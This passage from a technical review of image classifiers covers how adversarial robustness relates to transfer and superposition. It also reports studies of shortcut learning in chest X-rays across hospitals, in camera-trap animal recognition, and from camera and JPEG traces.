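Salman and colleagues suggest that the best limit depends on how fine the useful details are. If a single faint pixel determined the class, a network trained to ignore changes of that size could not do the task, while a standard network could. CIFAR images have few pixels, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each pixel over a wide area, so their useful patterns survive larger perturbations. When they first shrank the images of all 12 tasks to 32 by 32 pixels, the limit affected all the tasks similarly.

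It is less clear why robust features transfer well. One hypothesis is that they resemble the features people use. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels with the most influence on a robust network's loss tended to follow visible features such as edges, while those for a standard network looked like noise. But robust networks still differ from people in some ways. The strongly adversarially trained ResNet-50 discussed earlier favoured shape over texture, yet recognised shapes poorly when they appeared alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which covers 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, also disputes that robustness is enough for a network to categorise images as people do.

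The evidence for better transfer comes from experiments with ResNets, so the advantage may not extend to the transformers and image-text models that people now often adapt. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, also found that networks made robust on ImageNet did not stay robust after all their weights were trained further on CIFAR-10, so robust training can provide a better starting point without making the final classifier robust.

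### Does a robust network have fewer features?

If adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile features, the network may have fewer features to represent. This would reduce superposition, the overlap between features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis later found that adversarial training reduced superposition in such networks, but did not establish why.

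Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the network drops its non-robust features and so has fewer features to fit into the same space. The experiments used the same kind of small network, with 20 units for 100 artificial features. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The weak features represented non-robust ones.

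After adversarial training, the network kept the 30 strong features and dropped all 70 weak ones at each of the four levels of sparsity tested (the share of features absent from a typical example). At the two highest levels, a network with standard training kept all 100 features, so it had enough room for the weak ones.

The data almost guaranteed this result. The adversary could change each example by about 1, a tenth of the example's average size, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so a single perturbation could overwhelm any weak feature. The task also had no classes, so "non-robust" meant only that a feature was weak, not that it predicted a label. Elimadi acknowledges that the next step is to test the explanation on real networks.

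Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders to estimate the number of features. They calculated each feature's share *pᵢ* of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

*F* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

Four equally active features give *F* = 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, *F* is only about 1.2.

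Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in some networks and increased it in others. The number rose up to twofold on tasks with two classes, such as telling two handwritten digits apart, and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. That growth disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide.

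Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop features. This may explain why Gorton and Lewis saw signs of less superposition in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10. The measure used by Bereska and colleagues depends on how well the autoencoder works, and they recommend using it for comparisons, not as a literal count. It also doesn't identify which features a network has dropped or added, so a robust network could ignore many fragile patterns in its input and still represent more features than a standard one.

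## Observations from hospitals, camera traps and photo collections

In most of the experiments so far, researchers deliberately made the test images different from the training images. Differences also arise naturally when a classifier trained at one hospital or in one forest is used in another. These cases show whether shortcuts matter outside the laboratory, but a new site usually differs from the old one in many ways at once.

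### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. According to labels based on radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

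The table gives each network's AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
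| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on data from one of the first two hospitals did clearly worse at the other. Their losses in Indiana were smaller and not statistically significant.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but scored much lower on each hospital separately. In the combined set, an X-ray from Mount Sinai is far more likely to show pneumonia than one from NIH, so it helps to know where an X-ray came from. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The hospital no longer helps when all the X-rays come from one place, which probably explains much of the fall to 0.815 in Indiana. That score is still higher than the network's scores within Mount Sinai or NIH, so the fall does not show that the network was worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana.

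Networks can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained by Zech and colleagues did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. It responded strongly to the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image each indicated the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the marker would probably not hide the source.

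Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%. A network could therefore use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, even within one hospital.

To test whether networks use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the first two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set. When the two hospitals had equal rates, a network could still recognise the hospital, but this no longer helped it predict pneumonia.

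| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Making the hospital uninformative lowered the AUC at the training hospitals by 0.07 to 0.16 and raised it in Indiana by 0.03 to 0.09. The gain is less certain than the loss because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana AUC of 0.732 runs from 0.645 to 0.819, which includes three of the other four Indiana AUCs.

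Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled with this condition show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tubes. Such a network might do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but miss patients who have not yet received a tube.

### Restricting a network to the lungs

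*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2022) compares two ways to make a network ignore everything outside the lungs. In the first, a program outlines the lungs and erases the rest of the X-ray before classification. The second, called ISNet, shows the network the whole X-ray but penalises it during training for using the background. A program traces the class scores back through the layers to estimate how much each pixel raised or lowered them, and any influence from outside the lungs adds to the loss. ISNet needs the lung outlines only during training.

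In their tuberculosis training set, all the X-rays with tuberculosis came from one collection and all the healthy ones from another, so a network could learn an almost perfect shortcut by recognising the collection instead of the disease. The COVID-19 training set also mixed sources. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a network's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

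| Network | Tuberculosis, same sources | Tuberculosis, new source | COVID-19, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, whole X-ray | Over 0.985 | 0.566 | 0.546 |
| Background erased | 0.955 | 0.576 | 0.645 |
| Background penalised | 0.974 | 0.738 | 0.773 |

On tuberculosis, the penalty slightly lowered the score on the original sources and raised it by 0.17 on the new one. Erasing the background lowered the score more on the original sources and barely raised it on the new one, although it helped with COVID-19.

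Both methods restrict the network to the lungs, so the difference between them must have another cause. An image with the background erased still shows the outline of the lungs, which might differ between collections, and the outlining program may sometimes cut off signs of disease. The penalty may also reduce overfitting. The benefit of ISNet therefore does not measure only the harm done by backgrounds.

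A network trained on lungs alone also does poorly on whole X-rays. When Bassi and colleagues left the area around the lungs in the test images, the COVID-19 network's score fell from 0.645 to 0.217. The ImageNet-9 network trained on black backgrounds had a similar problem with ordinary photographs.

### Animals at new locations

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or movement, so each one keeps photographing the same background. If a camera mostly records coyotes, its background becomes a good predictor of the label "coyote", but only at that location.

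In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied camera-trap images of 15 classes of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception-v3 network on 13,553 images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at the same locations on different days and on images from nine new locations. One version of the network used whole images and another used only the rectangle around the animal.

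Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, repeated the comparison with newer networks and a program that finds the animals. They also tried removing the background left inside the rectangle. The table gives error rates, and those for the newer study are averages over three networks.

| Study | Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|---|
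| Beery | Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Beery | Cropped | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Vyskočil | Whole image | 15.4% | 44.1% |
| Vyskočil | Cropped | 11.0% | 24.3% |
| Vyskočil | Cropped, background removed | 12.7% | 26.5% |

Cropping lowered the error at both familiar and new locations. If it only removed a helpful background, it should have raised the error at familiar locations. But cropping also enlarges the animal. This matters most for small animals, which remain hard to classify, as Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) note in *To crop or not to crop*.

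In the original study, cropping removed 57% of the errors at familiar locations and 52% at new ones. Cropping also enlarges the animal, and this could explain the entire improvement if it removes slightly more than half of the errors at any location. The gap in error between familiar and new locations shrank from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the ratio of the error at new locations to the error at familiar ones rose from 2.2 to 2.4.

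The newer study gives more support to the background explanation, since cropping removed 28% of the errors at familiar locations and 45% at new ones. However, its new-location results come from the dataset's validation images, which all came from one camera. Removing the rest of the background made two of the three networks less accurate at this location and slightly improved the third. The program that separates animals from backgrounds often failed on small animals and infrared pictures, so part of this loss may come from images it damaged.

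Training on more pictures from the same places did not close the accuracy gap between familiar and new locations. Beery and colleagues measured 80.6% accuracy at new locations after training on a quarter of the cropped images from each location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The overall mix of species probably does not explain the gap either, because it was similar in the two test sets.

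### Does cropping still help?

Cropping camera-trap images to the animal is now standard practice. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a large comparison in which cropping raised the average F1 score by around 25%. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) explains that finding the animal first and classifying the crop afterwards lets separate programs handle the two tasks. This is useful because finding an animal is a similar problem in most regions, whereas naming the species depends on the region.

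Murray, Bowland and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees*, tested whether cropping helps only by enlarging the animal. They trained three networks to detect visible signs of leprosy in camera-trap videos from Guinea-Bissau. The test set included cameras and chimpanzees absent from training. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy animals, was 71% with whole frames of 224 × 224 pixels. Whole frames four times as wide and high raised it only to 73%, while crops raised it to 85%.

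Extra detail alone therefore probably does not explain the improvement from cropping, and removing the background may not explain the rest. A crop also shows the network which animal the label describes, whereas a whole frame counted as diseased if any chimpanzee in it had leprosy. Replacing the background inside the crops with grey lowered balanced accuracy from 85% to 80%. Murray and colleagues think habitat is an unlikely clue to leprosy and suspect that the editing removed some of the affected skin.

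Cropping also leaves other differences between locations in place. *WildIng* (2026) develops a method for handling the shift between African and American camera traps, and its images are already cropped to the animals. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on a broad range of species, on crops from 546 camera traps. Without further training, it was more than 90% accurate at 161 of them but only 50% to 80% accurate at another 162. They had enlarged each crop by 50% to keep some of the background, so the crops could still contain some location cues.

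### Traces of the camera

Cropping cannot remove a cue that is present throughout the image. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, and these can predict what a photograph shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. *Invisible Shortcuts* tests whether networks learn such traces because they predict the labels.

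The researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding some detail. They compressed a chosen share of each class's images with the assigned setting and the rest with random settings, then trained ResNet-50 networks on these images. As this share grew, the networks became more accurate on test images compressed in the same way. Large shares lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, while small ones had no noticeable effect. The networks also became better at identifying the make of camera, although the researchers had linked only the compression to the class.

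A similar effect appeared with real camera settings. Networks were trained on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, selected so that the link between topic and camera settings was weak, natural or strong. Those trained on the set with the strongest link were the worst at recognising ImageNet classes, and those trained on the set with the weakest link were the best.

To reduce the traces' influence in ordinary ImageNet training, the researchers added blur, greyscale conversion and random colour changes to the training images. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-50.

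| Test | Standard training | With added changes |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the camera's make, from nine options | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| Classifying damaged photographs | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| Classifying drawings and other renditions | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| Classifying sketches | 26.4% | 30.0% |

The network lost 0.9 percentage points on the original kind of photograph and gained 0.8 to 3.6 points on the shifted tests. It also became less sensitive to the type of camera. In one test, the network matched a photograph with another of the same subject from a different type of camera. Its success rate initially varied by 3.5 points depending on which type of camera had taken the wrong candidates. The added changes reduced this difference to 1.6 points.

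Blur and greyscale also discourage a network from using colour and fine texture, which sketches often lack, so camera traces may explain only part of the gain. A more targeted method adds a layer to an already trained network and trains that layer to hide the compression settings. This improved accuracy on many of the shifted tests, especially for the networks most sensitive to the traces, but sometimes lowered it for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. The traces are also useful for some tasks, and networks trained on images whose compression was strongly linked to their class were better at telling AI-generated images from real ones.

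### What else changes between sites

A fall in accuracy at a new site can have causes other than shortcuts. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana ones came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also counted X-rays as pneumonia when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The hospitals therefore differed in their patients and definitions of pneumonia, as well as their equipment.

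A classifier's performance can fall even at the same site. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a longer period. At a fixed camera trap, the vegetation, weather and animals change over time. In a sample of 20 cameras, Jeon and colleagues found that simple retraining on each camera's earlier images lowered average accuracy on later ones from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the drop partly to changing backgrounds and partly to having few examples of some species.

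Comparing two networks at the same new site avoids some of these problems, because both are tested on the same patients or animals. But the networks may differ in more than their use of one cue. For example, cropping out the background can also enlarge the animal in the image. Swapping backgrounds in the laboratory separates the causes better because the object stays the same, but the images are less natural.

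The experiment with different pneumonia rates comes close to isolating the hospital cue in real X-rays, but it has a similar weakness. With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, about 990 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia came from one hospital, compared with 500 from each when the rates were equal. The networks trained on less balanced data may therefore have done worse in Indiana partly because they had seen less varied examples of pneumonia.
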